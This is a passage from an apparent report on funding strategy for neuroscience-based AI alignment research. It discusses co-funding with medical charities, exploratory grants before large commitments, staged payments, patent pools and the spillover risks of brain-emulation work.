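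A small safety grant could plausibly change what a health project studies. Suppose a medical charity is already spending $9 million to map the hunger circuits in the hypothalamus, and $1 million more would extend the map to the circuits for parenting. The safety funder would get results that might have cost it $10 million on its own. The workshop's organisers saw the same opportunity, but warned that outside investors might have different goals and distract researchers from alignment. A funder could reduce that risk by paying only when the team delivers the map of the parenting circuits.

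A donor who cares about health as well as AI can add the value for patients to the formula. But it would be a coincidence if the best project for AI safety were also the best for patients. If most of a project's expected value comes from medicine, the donor should compare it with other medical projects before counting it as a good use of a safety budget.

### Small grants before large ones

The workshop's organisers considered whether to put most of the money into one ambitious technology, such as whole brain emulation, or spread it across many. Concentrated funding could make one approach work sooner, and early success might attract more investors. But if that approach proved impossible, the funder would have nothing else to rely on. The organisers favoured exploring many approaches while little is known about any of them, then concentrating on the most promising. They also wanted a closer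 look at the costs and obstacles before anyone moved substantial money away from other alignment research.

Exploring several approaches before choosing one can raise the chance of success. Suppose five approaches would each cost $10 million to develop, only one would work, and a funder has $12 million. If the funder chooses at random, it has a 20% chance of success. If it first spends $400,000 testing each approach, and the tests identify the right one half the time, its chance rises to 50%, and it still has the $10 million to develop that approach. However, the tests take time, so they are less attractive to someone who expects AGI very soon.

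Some technologies suit this strategy better than others. Sandberg notes that the first studies in a new area often teach researchers a lot, whereas some technologies need heavy investment before they improve much. Training AI models on people's emotional reactions probably fits the first case, since a small study could show whether the idea deserves more money. Mapping whole brains is closer to the second. E11 Bio has already shown that its barcodes work in a small piece of tissue, and testing another small piece would reveal little about whether the method can map a whole brain for $30 million.

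Cvitkovic suggests several inexpensive ways to begin. For tens of thousands of dollars, a donor could bring AI safety researchers and neuroscientists together to plan experimental tests of Byrnes's hypotheses. For less than $100,000, forecasters could estimate when a brain scanner will be able to predict a person's moral judgments with more than 90% accuracy, which would help funders estimate *p* for proposals that rely on such scanners. For a similar sum, a donor could start a patent pool, in which a group jointly controls important inventions and sets the terms for using them. The pool might limit harmful devices, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from using a published finding about how brains learn.

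Exploratory grants also let a funder change its mind about what counts as protective. Nielsen wonders whether such judgments just reflect the concerns of the time, since people worried more about nanotechnology in 2002 and worry more about superintelligence now. A five-year commitment to build a brain-mapping facility is hard to reverse if opinion changes in the second year. A funder can make stopping easier by paying in stages and agreeing in advance what results, or what new evidence of spillover, would end the grant.

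Small grants can be the worst choice for brain emulation because they may pay only for the partial results that help AI companies. A funder who is unsure about emulation could start with better ways of preserving and scanning brain tissue, which would be useful even if no one ever emulates a person.
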